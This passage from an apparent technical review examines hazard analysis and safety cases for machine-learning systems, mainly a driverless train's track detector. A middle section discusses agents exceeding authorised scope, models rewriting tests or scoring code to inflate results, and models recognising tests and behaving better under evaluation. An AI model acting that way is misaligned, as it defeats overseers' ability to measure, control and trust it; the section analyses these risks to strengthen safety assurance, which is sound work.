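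These studies give good evidence that popular test sets leave out many difficult situations and that the checklist can identify some of them. But they don't measure how many difficulties the checklist leaves out. To measure that, someone would have to collect failures that occur in operation and count how many match a checklist entry. Most of the programs were also conventional, not neural networks. Willers and colleagues recommend this kind of HAZOP for choosing test cases. But a network's failures can be unintuitive, so experts who write a checklist by imagining difficult scenes are likely to miss scenes that look easy to people but are difficult for the network.

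Difficulties can also combine. Low sun and wet rails, for example, may each be harmless alone but make the track invisible together. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) considers using the checklist to measure how complete a test set is, and notes that the number of combinations explodes when developers try to test systematically. The 289 entries for stereo vision form 41,616 pairs, which is more than any team will photograph.

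The checklist's creators did not consider it final and planned to add what people learned in testing and operation. It once had 947 entries, and according to *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, it now has over 1,000. This growth is a sign of good maintenance, but it also means that a team that had dealt with all 947 entries would still have missed some concerns.

A team can roughly estimate how many concerns it has missed by having two groups search separately. Suppose the first group finds 30 concerns, the second finds 24, and 18 concerns are on both lists. The second group has found 18 of the first group's 30, or 60%. If it has also found 60% of all concerns, the total is 24/0.6 = 40. The two groups have found 36 between them, so about four are missing. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, and software engineers have used the same calculation to estimate how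 many bugs remain after a review.

The estimate assumes that the groups search independently and that all concerns are about equally easy to find. Neither is likely to be true. People with the same training tend to find and miss the same concerns, which makes the estimated total too small. The estimate also leaves out concerns that nobody could have thought of.

### Failure modes and control structures

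In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component of a system can fail, then work out the effects of each failure and how to prevent or detect it. This works well for a valve, which can stick open, stick closed or leak, but a neural network has no comparable short list of ways to fail.

One way round this is to treat the steps of development as the components. For example, annotators labelling images for the track detector might stop marking the rails where they become very thin in the distance. The network would then learn to ignore distant track, where detecting a person matters most because the train takes so long to stop. The usual test wouldn't reveal the problem if the same annotators had labelled the test images, since the mask would agree with the labels. A second team might reveal it by labelling some of the images by different means, such as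 a map of the line. So the FMEA yields a concern ("incorrect labels"), a specific form of it, its effect on the train and a way to detect it.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the whole system. The team first names the losses and hazards to prevent, such as the train failing to brake for a person on the track. It then draws the control structure, which shows which parts give commands and what feedback they receive. On the train, a driving computer commands the brakes and receives feedback that includes reports from the obstacle detector, which relies on the mask.

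For each command, the team considers how it could be unsafe. The driving computer might fail to command the brakes, command them when there is no need, command them too late, or release them too early. Finally, the team looks for scenarios that would lead to each of these errors.

Some of the scenarios are familiar, such as a mask with a gap where the person is standing. Others involve no error by the network. For example, the line might divide ahead and the mask correctly show both branches, but the obstacle software treats the left branch as the train's route when the points are set for the right. The software then classifies a person on the right-hand branch as being beside the route. A team that examined only the track detector would find no fault. Cases like this are a good reason to follow Adelard's recommendation to consider the entire system before focusing the hazard analysis on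 the AI component.

*AV-SLAF*, a framework for analysing autonomous vehicles, combines STPA with descriptions of the operating conditions and a model of the vehicle's internal logic. A case study on autonomous port vehicles produced a partial tree of causes for the planning and control module and 84 pairs, each consisting of a performance limitation and a triggering condition. This is a useful amount of material for a safety case, but the count doesn't indicate how many concerns the analysis missed.

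All three methods depend on what the team draws or writes down at the start. HAZOP covers the chosen parameters, FMEA the listed components or steps, and STPA the control structure. Within these limits, a team can claim to have been thorough and a reviewer can check that claim. But a maintenance worker who resets the camera by hand will not appear in the STPA results unless someone has included the worker in the control diagram.

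### Causal models of the environment and the system

Some researchers want to replace such starting points with explicit models of cause and effect. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) proposes basing safety cases for machine learning on a causal model of safety, with four categories of evidence. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025), written for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, analyses why arguments about autonomous systems remain uncertain and suggests extensions to conventional methods that "may go some way" to closing the gaps.

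*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal model of the conditions in which a system can operate safely. The model covers the environment, the context and the inside of the system, and combines fixed constraints with probabilities and causal dependencies. People can read it and software can check it. The paper's example is hazard analysis for automated driving.

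A structural causal model consists of variables, each of which is a function of its direct causes and of an extra term for everything the model leaves out. A very small one for the track detector might have three variables: the weather $W$, the contrast between rails and ground $C$, and whether the mask misses part of the track $M$:

$$C = f(W, U_C), \qquad M = g(C, U_M)$$

Here $U_C$ and $U_M$ are the extra terms, assumed to be independent of the weather and of each other. In this model, weather affects the mask only by changing the contrast.

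The model therefore predicts that, among images with the same contrast, the mask will miss track equally often in wet and dry weather, and the developers can check this. Suppose it misses track in 2% of the dry images and 6% of the wet ones (these figures are invented too). If there are enough images to rule out chance, the model must be wrong, and wet weather must also affect the mask in another way. The developers look at the wet images and find that the network mistakes reflections in puddles for rails, a problem nobody had to think of beforehand.

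This is an advantage over a checklist, which makes no such predictions. But it works only because someone recorded the weather. If the network fails whenever a certain type of gravel lies between the rails, and nobody has recorded the gravel, the failures will look like random noise in $U_M$. So the data can reveal gaps in a causal model, but a model with no visible gaps may still be incomplete.

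Other work in this direction also achieves only a limited kind of completeness. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2024) sort the conditions in a driving scenario by their role in the causal chain, so that engineers can refine the model gradually. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) converts causal dependencies from fault trees into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with probabilities attached. It defines a data set's completeness as the extent to which the data cover scenarios relevant to the stated safety goals. A data set without any floods can therefore count as complete if no stated goal concerns flooded track.

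### Language models, agents and cars that take instructions

Many entries on the published lists also apply to large language models. For example, their training data can be biased or poisoned, and small changes in the input can disrupt their output. The lists become harder to apply when a system does more than give an answer.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that classical safety cases rely on known failure modes, whereas developers discover the capabilities of modern AI systems only after training. Unexpected behaviours may appear only in tests that resemble real use, for example when a user gets round a model's restrictions by asking it to play a role. The model may also belong to another company that updates it without notice, so the safety case no longer describes the system in use. The track detector's developers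 can avoid this last problem by freezing its parameters. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, a 2025 proposal for structuring such arguments, also particularly emphasises new hazardous behaviours that come with advanced capabilities.

Cars that take spoken or written instructions show how a new kind of input brings new concerns. A vision-language-action (VLA) model produces driving actions from camera images and language. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, point out that a passenger could tell such a car to reverse, and that the car might obey without checking what was behind it. The car could then hit someone even if its perception worked perfectly. They say that earlier approaches to safety cases for automated driving do not address hazards from user instructions.

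To find these hazards, they extended a standard hazard analysis and tried it on SimLingo, a driving model that runs in a simulator. They listed five functions, such as processing the camera image and rejecting dangerous instructions, and considered how each could fail. They combined these failures with nine situations, such as overtaking, stopping or being at an intersection, and rated how severe, likely and controllable the results would be. They also added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car accepts a harmless instruction. From this analysis they derived two reusable pieces of argument, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting suitable ones.

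The second piece is easy to forget, because a car that refused every instruction would pass any test of the first. Yu and colleagues justify it partly by the penalty points the car would otherwise collect in the simulator, which is a weak reason for a safety goal. A better reason is that the car might refuse an instruction to pull over for a sick passenger. Their nine situations are all things a vehicle does, and none varies the instructions themselves, which could be ambiguous, contradict an earlier instruction or come from a child in the back seat. Applying guide words to the instructions would be an easy way to extend the analysis.

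An agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a command line or a web browser, can also act beyond its authorised scope. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might succeed by using a password it found to change a database it was not authorised to touch. The 2024 Bosch entry on misalignment between intention, specification and implementation describes a similar concern, but the evidence for an agent must also cover which actions it may take, including when the quickest way to finish a task would exceed its permissions.

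Agents can also exploit how a task is scored. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models had raised their scores by modifying the tests or scoring code, or by getting the answers used to check their work. The perception lists include the concern that a metric may ignore safety, but here even a sensible metric may give a worthless result, because the model has interfered with the measurement. The track detector has no access to the program that calculates its IoU, so its developers have no reason to worry about this.

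In hindsight, a HAZOP could have produced these concerns, but only if the team had chosen the right parameters. Applying the guide word "as well as" to the parameter "actions" gives an agent that does more than its task, and applying "more" to "knowledge of the situation" gives a model that can tell it is being tested. A team working on pedestrian detectors would have had little apparent reason to choose a model's knowledge of its situation as a parameter.

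### When a model recognises a test

Test recognition is the most damaging of these concerns for a safety case, because it affects the evidence about all the others. Developers use a model's behaviour in tests to predict its behaviour in use. If the model can distinguish tests from use and behaves differently in each, the prediction fails.

Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied models' awareness of being tested with OpenAI in September 2025. They found that models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. By manipulating this awareness, they also found evidence that it made models act covertly less often, and that a lack of it made them do so more often. Good test results may therefore be partly due to models' awareness that they are being tested.

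A simple calculation illustrates the effect. Let $h$ be the rate of harmful behaviour when the model takes a situation to be real, $g$ the rate when it recognises a test, and $r$ the share of tests it recognises. The developers will measure

$$m = (1 - r)\,h + r\,g$$

With invented values of $h$ = 2%, $g$ = 0 and $r$ = 90%, the measured rate is 0.2%. That is a tenth of the rate in use, provided the model never mistakes real use for a test. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of 0.2%.

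One could call this a form of distributional shift, since the test inputs differ from the real ones in some way that the model detects. The track detector has a similar problem if its test images all come from sunny days, but its developers can list the differences that matter, such as weather and camera height, and collect better images. With a language model, any detail might reveal that it is a test, including an unusually tidy folder of files or a temptation that is too convenient. A more capable model may also recognise tests that an earlier one did not.

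Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise safety cases for advanced AI on related grounds. They think too many of these argue that a model is safe to release because its developers tested it at the point of release and found no problems. Aircraft engineers, they point out, can cite design decisions that reduce the risk of a crash as well as tests in which their planes didn't crash. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to use evidence from the whole life of a system in the same way, such as how they changed the training to limit a dangerous capability.

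That would make the argument less dependent on tests at release, but it wouldn't remove the problem, because developers generally have to test the model again to show that a change in training worked. They can make the tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real use, and they can monitor the model after release. Searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests is of limited help, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, so a lack of such remarks doesn't show that $r$ is small.

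## Turning a concern into requirements that pass or fail

Once a team has listed its concerns, it has to decide what counts as dealing with each one. "Inaccurate data labels" is too vague to test, so the developers of the track detector can count how many labels a reviewer has to correct, or train a network on deliberately corrupted labels and measure how much its performance drops. In LAISC, the team turns each concern into checks of this kind, called verifiable requirements, which the evidence either meets or fails.

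### The four steps of LAISC

The team selects the concerns that matter for its system and breaks each one down into goals, because the same concern can mean different things depending on where a system operates. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that fog and heavy rain affect the safety of a regional train, but usually not the safety of a vehicle that stays inside a factory. The team keeps splitting each goal until it is specific enough for a metric to give meaningful evidence about it.

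The team derives one or more verifiable requirements from each goal. Most of these combine a metric with a threshold, which a group of safety, AI and domain experts has to choose. In the last step, the developers apply the metrics at the appropriate stages of the life cycle. If a result fails a requirement, they apply a mitigation, such as relabelling, and measure again. They repeat this until the system meets every requirement.

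The results go into a table with one row for each combination of concern, stage, goal, requirement and measure. The rows below are shortened from the train study. "G" stands for a goal and "VR" for a verifiable requirement.

| Concern | Life-cycle stage | Goal | Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate data labels | Data collection and preparation | G1.1: a labelling process that ensures accurate labels | VR1.1.1: the process follows established quality-assurance guidelines | Labelling guidelines |
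| Inaccurate data labels | Data collection and preparation | G1.1 | VR1.1.2: annotators pass a test on the guidelines | Knowledge test |
| Inaccurate data labels | Data collection and preparation | G1.2: evidence on label accuracy and its effect on the model | VR1.2.1: a person has reviewed more than x% of the labels | Inspection of a sample |
| Inaccurate data labels | Data collection and preparation | G1.2 | VR1.2.2: inaccurate labels change performance by no more than a set tolerance | Sensitivity analysis |
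| Inaccurate data labels | Data collection and preparation | G1.3: automatic detection of inaccurate labels, and a reasonable remedy | VR1.3: the team revises or removes every image whose label score is below a threshold | Confident learning |
| Lack of robustness | Modelling | G3.1: adversarial attacks are not relevant to this system | VR3.1: a team with safety, AI and domain expertise approves the argument for this | Written argument |

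Safety engineers will find the format familiar because IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, also uses tables to recommend actions for particular problems.

If the developers repeat the last step until everything passes, always measuring on the same test images, they may eventually pass by luck, so they should keep some fresh images for the final measurement. Some requirements may also be impossible to meet. The 2024 description of LAISC has no step for this case, though the process that Schnitzer and colleagues published in 2023 does.

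### AI Hazard Management and the power-grid study

The 2023 process, called AI Hazard Management, follows ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management. At every stage of the system's life cycle, the developers identify the relevant concerns, assess whether the effect of each is tolerable, and treat those whose effect is not. To assess a technical concern, they choose a metric and an acceptance criterion. For a procedural concern, they rely on a written justification that has been checked.

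Treating one concern can make another worse. For example, training a network to withstand noisy input may lower its accuracy on clean input, so Schnitzer and colleagues want developers to measure both again afterwards. If the team concludes that it cannot meet a criterion, it has to document this, notify the developer and add other safeguards. A team using LAISC would benefit from the same rule, because otherwise the easiest way to finish the table is to loosen a threshold.

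The researchers tried this process on the power-grid case, in which a neural network looks for a dangerous type of ground fault. They simulated the process in the four hours of interviews mentioned earlier, spread over three sessions, rather than running it alongside the project. They reported on four of the 24 entries: discriminatory bias, lack of robustness, transparency to end users, and data drift.

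For robustness, the team planned to add realistic disturbances to the measurements, set a maximum tolerable drop in performance, and retrain the network if the drop exceeded that limit. The paper then continues on the assumption that the drop was too large, but it reports no measured drop, threshold or result after retraining. For transparency, the team would show operators the input that led to an alarm. For data drift, it would periodically compare new measurements with the training data.

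This shows that people who know a real project can use the process to produce sensible plans. It doesn't show that the process made the network safer, or that a different team would have made the same decisions. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that the case "showed the framework's effectiveness", but a simulated application can't show that. A more informative trial would have two teams work through the same project separately and compare which concerns each excluded and why.

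### Justifying an exclusion

Excluding a concern saves the team all the later work on it, so the exclusion deserves as much scrutiny as a passed test. The train study excludes adversarial attacks and makes their irrelevance a goal (G3.1) with its own requirement (VR3.1), so a reviewer can find the decision in the table and object to it.

Schnitzer and colleagues give two reasons for the exclusion. The system's risk analysis rated the likelihood of such an attack as negligible, and even academics question whether it is worth testing and hardening a model against one.

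The likelihood argument is plausible but incomplete. Someone who wants to harm a train has simpler means than designing a pattern that fools its camera. But a pattern that works on one train may work on every train with the same network, and an attacker can copy a published one. Engineers can use records of broken cables to estimate how often a cable breaks, but past records are little help in predicting what a person will do once driverless trains are common. Pavlitska and colleagues rated physical attacks on cars as moderately feasible, which is hard to reconcile with "negligible" unless trains differ from cars in some relevant way. Engineers should explain that difference in the safety case.

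The other reason is much weaker, because it is about the remedy. If hardening a network against attacks doesn't work, the network remains vulnerable. That might justify spending the money on a second sensor instead, but it doesn't make the attacks irrelevant.

The team also has to state the limits of the exclusion. An advertisement beside the line that happens to look like rails is not an attack, and neither is graffiti, but both could have the same effect on the mask. A team that excluded all misleading patterns would miss these cases. It would also help to record what would make the team reconsider the exclusion, such as a published attack on a similar detector. VR3.1 requires only that a team with the right expertise approves the argument.

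The power-grid study also sets adversarial attacks aside, because an attacker would need extreme effort to create false data and get them into the system. This reason is somewhat more convincing here than for the train, where an attacker only has to stand near the line, but power grids also attract attackers with more resources.

Its exclusion of discriminatory bias has a different flaw. The researchers excluded it because the network receives only voltage and current measurements. But according to the study's own entry on data drift, grids differ in temperature and humidity, and equal performance in different locations is not guaranteed. If most of the training data came from the grid of a prosperous region, the network might miss more faults in a poorer one, putting people there at greater risk of wildfire. This would count as discriminatory bias under the 2023 list, whose definition includes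 groups being poorly represented in the data.

The team plans to retrain the network for each new location as part of its work on data drift. That is a reasonable way to handle the concern, but the record lists the concern only as irrelevant and needing no action. The team should include its plan in the exclusion. It could write that the network receives no data about individuals, and that the team will compare detection rates between regions when it deals with data drift.

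*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025), a follow-up on the driverless train, keeps discriminatory bias on the list of concerns for the obstacle detector. It excludes concept drift, a change in the relationship between the input and the right output, on the grounds that humans will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. This is true, but humans are only one kind of obstacle. The operator might also change the rules on which objects the train has to brake for, which would change the right output for the same image.

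### Inaccurate labels: the labelling process

The track detector learns from masks that annotators draw by hand or with the help of software. Schnitzer and colleagues worry mainly about systematic labelling errors, because networks can often learn well despite random ones.

Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, tested this on brain scans. They trained four kinds of network to outline tumours while altering the training masks, and scored the results with the Dice score, a measure of overlap similar to IoU. When they distorted every mask at random, even unrealistically large distortions cost only 4 to 6% of the score. When they shifted every mask by 5 pixels in the same direction, the loss was about 10%, and at 30 pixels three of the four networks lost about 53%. A network can average out errors that point in different directions, but it has no way to tell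 that a consistent error is an error. (Not every consistent error did so much damage. Cutting off the left half of every tumour cost only 5 to 8%.)

The direction of the error matters too. *Quantitative Impact of Label Noise on the Quality of Segmentation* (2019), which also used brain scans, found that masks drawn too large bias a network towards recall, so it finds more of the true region but also marks more area outside it.

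Railway data can contain systematic errors if annotators differ on what to label as track. Schnitzer and colleagues mention that one annotator might mark only the metal of the rails and another the entire track structure. Railway data sets make such distinctions. For example, *Railway LiDAR semantic segmentation based on intelligent semi-automated data annotation* (2024) treats "rail track" and "trackbed" as separate classes.

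G1.1 therefore requires a labelling process with a clear definition of what to mark. Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026) give a good example in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*. Their annotators draw a line along the outer edge of the head of each rail. At a set of points, they end the lines level with the tips of the movable blades. Where something hides a rail, they continue the line if they can reliably infer the rail's position. Otherwise they mark the area, and the evaluation ignores it.

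VR1.1.1 requires the process to follow established quality-assurance guidelines, and Schnitzer and colleagues suggest the labelling of ImageNet and COCO, two well-known image collections, as an example. ImageNet is not an ideal example because some of its labels have the same kind of ambiguity as rails and track beds. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) estimated that 645 ImageNet pictures of missiles carry the broader label "projectile".

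*Quality Assured* (2024) found that better instructions with pictures helped far more than annotation companies' internal quality checks. It compared the work of four companies with and without those checks. When the instructions were detailed, the checks made no difference to the median overlap score at two companies and improved it by less than 2% at the other two. A company could meet VR1.1.1 with an elaborate checking procedure and a vague half-page of instructions, so I would emphasize the definition itself and VR1.1.2, which tests whether the annotators know it.

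### Inaccurate labels: reviewing a sample and testing sensitivity

VR1.2.1 requires a person to review more than a set percentage of the labels. If the track detector has 20,000 labelled images, the requirement is "more than 5%", and inspectors review 2,000 images (10%), the team passes. All the numbers for the track detector here and below are invented.

But it would pass whatever the inspectors found, because the requirement sets a minimum amount of checking and no maximum number of errors. Schnitzer and colleagues consider it enough to report that the review took place. If the team picked the 2,000 masks at random and the inspectors had to correct 40 of them (2%), about 360 of the 18,000 unchecked masks are probably bad too. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, note that people mostly choose the size of such samples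 without justification, and show how to calculate the size needed for a given precision.

Human review also misses labelling errors. *Automated Quality Check of Sensor Data Annotations* (Freund, Naumann and colleagues, 2026) presents nine automatic checks for errors in railway labels, such as a track that extends into the sky or has two left rails. The checks found errors in 2.18% of about 1.65 million annotation elements in OSDaR23, a public railway data set that people had already inspected. The true rate is probably higher, because the checks cover only nine types of error.

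VR1.2.2 is about the effect of errors on the model. The developers train one network on accurate labels and an otherwise identical one on labels that they have altered. They test both on separate images with accurate labels, and require that

$$\left|\,\mathrm{mIoU}(F_{\mathrm{acc}}) - \mathrm{mIoU}(F_{\mathrm{inacc}})\,\right| \le \varepsilon$$

where $F_{\mathrm{acc}}$ and $F_{\mathrm{inacc}}$ are the two networks and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.03. The developers imitate careless drawing by moving the edges of the masks at random. The network with accurate labels scores 0.91 and the other 0.89. The difference is 0.02, so the requirement passes.

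Then the inspectors notice that in 30% of the images, some annotators have marked the whole track bed, including the gravel outside the rails. The developers alter the accurate labels in the same way and train again. This time the score falls by 0.07, from 0.91 to 0.84. This exceeds the tolerance, so the requirement fails. The team rewrites the definition, adds pictures, and has the affected images relabelled. A new inspection finds the mistake in 1% of images.

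For the new measurement, the developers have to spoil 1% of the labels, the share that is still wrong after relabelling. Spoiling 30% again would produce about the same drop as before, because relabelling the real data doesn't make a network less sensitive to bad labels. If the score is now 0.90, the drop is 0.01 and the requirement passes.

Meeting VR1.2.2 shows that a network is insensitive to a certain kind and amount of label error. It doesn't show whether the labels are correct, because a network trained on thousands of bad masks could pass and one trained on perfect labels could fail. The result is useful only alongside an inspection that finds which errors the data contain and how common they are. The team in the example passed at first because it had tested the wrong kind of error.

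A reassuring result from a small experiment may not hold for the full data set. This experiment needs accurate labels, which the developers may have only for the 2,000 images that the inspectors corrected, while the real detector trains on all 20,000. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that the result carries over only if the training setup is the same. The amount of data also seems to matter. When Vorontsov and Kadoury provided labels for only about 1% of patients, random distortions of the masks no longer affected the scores.

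### Inaccurate labels: confident learning

For G1.3, Schnitzer and colleagues propose confident learning, a method from Northcutt and colleagues for finding labels that are probably wrong. It compares the labels with a network's predictions in the following steps.

1. **Predict each label without having seen it.** The developers divide the data into, say, four parts, train a network on three and let it predict the fourth, then repeat this for the other parts. A network that had trained on a wrong label might simply have memorised it.
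2. **Calculate a threshold for each class.** The threshold $t_j$ for class $j$ is the average probability that the network gives to class $j$ among the examples labelled $j$. This corrects for a network that is generally more confident about one class than another.
3. **Count the confident disagreements.** An example labelled $i$ counts as really belonging to class $j$ if its predicted probability for $j$ is at least $t_j$. If several classes qualify, the most probable one wins, and if none does, the example doesn't count at all.
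4. **Scale the counts.** The method scales them up so that they match the number of examples with each label, which gives an estimate of how many labels of each kind are wrong.
5. **Remove or review the suspicious examples.**

For the track detector, each pixel can serve as an example. Suppose the thresholds are 0.80 for track and 0.95 for background. If the network assigns a 97% probability of background to a pixel labelled "track", the pixel counts as a probable error. At 90% it does not, though simply comparing the label with the prediction would have flagged it.

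Suppose 200 of 1,000 pixels are labelled "track". The method confidently counts 120 of these as track and 30 as background, and leaves out the other 50. Scaling the 150 counted pixels up to 200 gives 160 track and 40 background, so an estimated 40 pixels are wrongly labelled "track".

Lad and Mueller (2023), in *Estimating label quality and errors in semantic segmentation data via any model*, turned such pixel results into a score for a whole image, based on the share of pixels that confident learning flags. They tested this and six other scores on computer-generated street scenes after adding errors to the labels. They measured how often a randomly chosen mislabelled image scores worse than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one, where guessing would give 0.5. With one of their two networks, the confident learning score reached 0.999 for swapped classes, 0.904 for missing objects and 0.807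 for badly drawn outlines. Another score, which gives most weight to the worst pixels in each image, did better on missing objects (0.951) and bad outlines (0.863). A team might therefore do better not to tie VR1.3 to confident learning.

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, which is a poor description of errors in masks. *Learning to Segment from Noisy Annotations* (2023) points out that annotators usually make mistakes near the edges of objects, so neighbouring pixels tend to be wrong together. The track-bed mistake is an extreme case, since it affects the gravel beside the rails but not distant fields. If a minority of annotators make it, the network will mostly learn the right outline, and confident learning may flag their images. If nearly all of them make it, the network will learn to mark the gravel too, so its predictions will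 match the wrong labels and confident learning may flag the few correct ones.

VR1.3 lets the team revise or remove the flagged images, but revising is safer. On four real data sets, the detection method in *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets via Deep Learning* (2022) was right in only 47.5 to 67.5% of the cases it flagged. Many of the false alarms are likely to be images that are difficult for the network, such as track in fog, and deleting them would remove the examples the team most needs.

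Labels can meet all five requirements and still be wrong throughout. Suppose the guidelines tell annotators to mark only the metal of the rails, but the obstacle software also needs the space between them. The annotators know the guidelines, the inspectors check the masks against them, small errors make little difference to the network, and confident learning finds nothing because the labels are consistent. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a concern into goals can lose information, and that someone has to check whether the goals together cover the concern. Here, that person would have to ask the engineers who built the obstacle software what they need from the mask.

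### Requirements that depend on expert judgement

Some concerns have no useful metric. For "poor model design choices", such as an unsuitable type of network, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest requiring developers to justify their choices and "at least n independent experts" to review and approve the reasons, where n should depend on how critical the application is.

This requirement can pass or fail, but it mostly hides the judgement involved. It doesn't define what makes an expert independent, so an engineer from another department of the same company could count, even though they may be under the same deadline. It also doesn't limit how many experts the developers may ask. If n is three and they ask ten, seven can object and the requirement still passes.

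Raising n helps less when experts tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose each expert misses 30% of serious design flaws. If their mistakes were independent, three experts would all miss the same flaw only 2.7% of the time. But if 20% of flaws don't show in the written justification, perhaps because the developers never mention an alternative they should have tried, every expert will miss those, and at least 20% of flaws will go undetected however large n is.

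The requirement would be stronger if the team named the reviewers in advance, recorded their objections as well as their approval, and gave them access to the data and the model, not just the document. Where possible, the requirement should also include a test. For example, if the developers say that a large network is necessary, they can train a smaller one and show the reviewers how much worse it performs. The same applies to other rows of the table, where Zeller and Schnitzer also rely on reviews and documentation for the planning of performance requirements, the choice of data sources and the developers' understanding of their data.

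## Specification gaps: operating conditions, intended behaviour and metrics

A requirement for a train's track detector, such as "mIoU of at least 0.85 in fog", depends on earlier decisions about which conditions the train will meet, what a correct mask looks like, and which metric to use. If one of these decisions was wrong, the detector can pass the test and still be dangerous, and repeating the test more carefully won't reveal the mistake.

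### How engineers write an ODD for a railway

The safe.trAIn project led to a common vocabulary for railway operating conditions, the *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* (DIN DKE SPEC 99004, 2025) from DIN, the German standards institute. The research organisation Fraunhofer started and chaired the work. In *safe.trAIn*, Fraunhofer's final project report, Weiß, Drabek and colleagues distinguish an operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy from an ODD description.

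The taxonomy is a tree of categories that could matter to any automated train, with a way to measure each one. DIN has three main branches: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. An ODD description consists of values chosen from the tree for one operation. The entries below are invented.

| Branch | Attribute | Description for one regional line |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Track bed | Gravel |
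| Environmental conditions | Visibility | At least 300 m |
| Environmental conditions | Snow | Rail heads still visible |
| Dynamic elements | Objects near the track | People, cars, large animals |

Shakeri (2024) blames ambiguous terms in earlier definitions of the ODD for numerous misunderstandings about automated vehicles. Fraunhofer built an editor called the ODD Workbench to make railway ODDs precise enough for software to read. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Railway AI Systems*, engineers write some parts of the ODD as true-or-false statements and others as ranges or sets of options. They can also map ODD terms to the labels in a data set, and the tool then draws a diagram of the overlaps and gaps. For example, the diagram would show developers that the ODD includes level crossings but no image has that label.

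This compares one list of words with another. If neither list mentions tall grass between the rails, the diagram shows no gap.

Another safe.trAIn experiment exposed an omission of this kind, apparently by accident. Fraunhofer had developed PROWL, a method for spotting objects that do not belong to the ODD. For each class of object in the ODD, a general-purpose vision model turns five to ten example images into a list of numbers that represents the class. PROWL then compares every pixel of a new image with these lists and marks the pixel as unknown if none is similar enough. On images from a railway test site, PROWL flagged a person, a car and a shopping trolley on or near the track. It also flagged a small signal between two tracks, because no class in the ODD covered it.

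Weiß and colleagues count the signal as a correct detection, which it is under the specification. But signals are among the most common objects on a railway, and a train that braked for every unknown object would stop in front of this one. The sensible response is to correct the ODD. The developers could do so only because they had pictures of such a signal and someone looked at the result.

Following the DIN document is not enough to show that an ODD is adequate. It includes obstacle detection as an example, but its scope excludes requirements on the ODD for safety functions such as detecting people in a hazardous area. It also gives no ODD for any actual route and no method for assessing an ODD.

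### What an ODD leaves out

How much an ODD has to describe depends on which component it is for. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a description for a planner needs to cover only which lanes, signs and road users a junction contains, whereas one for a camera network would also need the lighting, colours and textures. At the level of pixels, even a 10 by 10 greyscale image with 256 possible shades per pixel can take more than 10<sup>240</sup> forms.

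An operational design domain (ODD) is always a coarse summary, and a single word in it can cover both mild and dangerous conditions. Suppose a train's track detector has to reach a mean intersection over union (mIoU) of 0.85 in rain. In this invented data set, 90% of the rain images show drizzle, where the detector scores 0.93, and 10% show a downpour, where it scores 0.33. The average is 0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.33 = 0.87, so the detector passes. But it is nearly useless in a downpour, and the ODD now seems to permit the train to run in one.

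Splitting "rain" in two would fix this case, but engineers can't split every condition this way, because the combinations multiply as they did with the visual checklist. *Insights from Railway Professionals* (2025) cites this "state explosion" as a reason to replace the ODD as the starting point for trains with a model of the whole operational domain. Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* reports that no guidance exists on how detailed an ODD should be.

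One solution is to make the ODD very small. *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) proposes "micro-ODDs" and begins with two tracks in the Munich North arrival yard, where a shunting locomotive runs on sight. Engineers can describe two tracks in detail and test them thoroughly, then add more micro-ODDs. For a regional line, they would still have to show that the micro-ODDs cover the entire route and that the train behaves safely when it passes from one to the next.

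*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) keeps the wide ODD but divides it into areas that can depend on each other. For example, the actors in a scene might depend on the weather. This lets testers concentrate on likely combinations. I think it's the more promising idea for a regional line, but it makes the safety argument depend on the probabilities, which will be least certain for rare events.

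The safety case needs a requirement that an ODD could fail. For example, railway staff who did not write the ODD could watch footage from every season on the line and note each object and condition that might matter. The ODD would pass if every note matched an entry and every entry had a measurable boundary. Measurable boundaries also matter in operation. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper on railway applications, quotes the DIN document's point that a defined ODD lets developers work out which sensing or data the system needs to detect that it has left its expected conditions. An entry like "bad light" would not help them do this because it has no measurable boundary.

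Such a review should catch the missing signal and probably the tall grass, but it will not catch things that a network responds to and people don't notice, such as a new kind of gravel. For these, Abrecht and colleagues recommend collecting data in many real situations, rather than on a test track or from a simulator, so that details nobody specified get into the data by chance.

Weiß, Zeller and Schoenhaar call an inadequate ODD a major safety concern for the entire development, because system requirements, tests and the safety case all build on it. The LAISC train study illustrates this. Its robustness requirement, VR3.2, has the form

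$$\mathrm{PI}(D_i) \ge v_i \quad \text{for every condition } i \text{ in the ODD}$$

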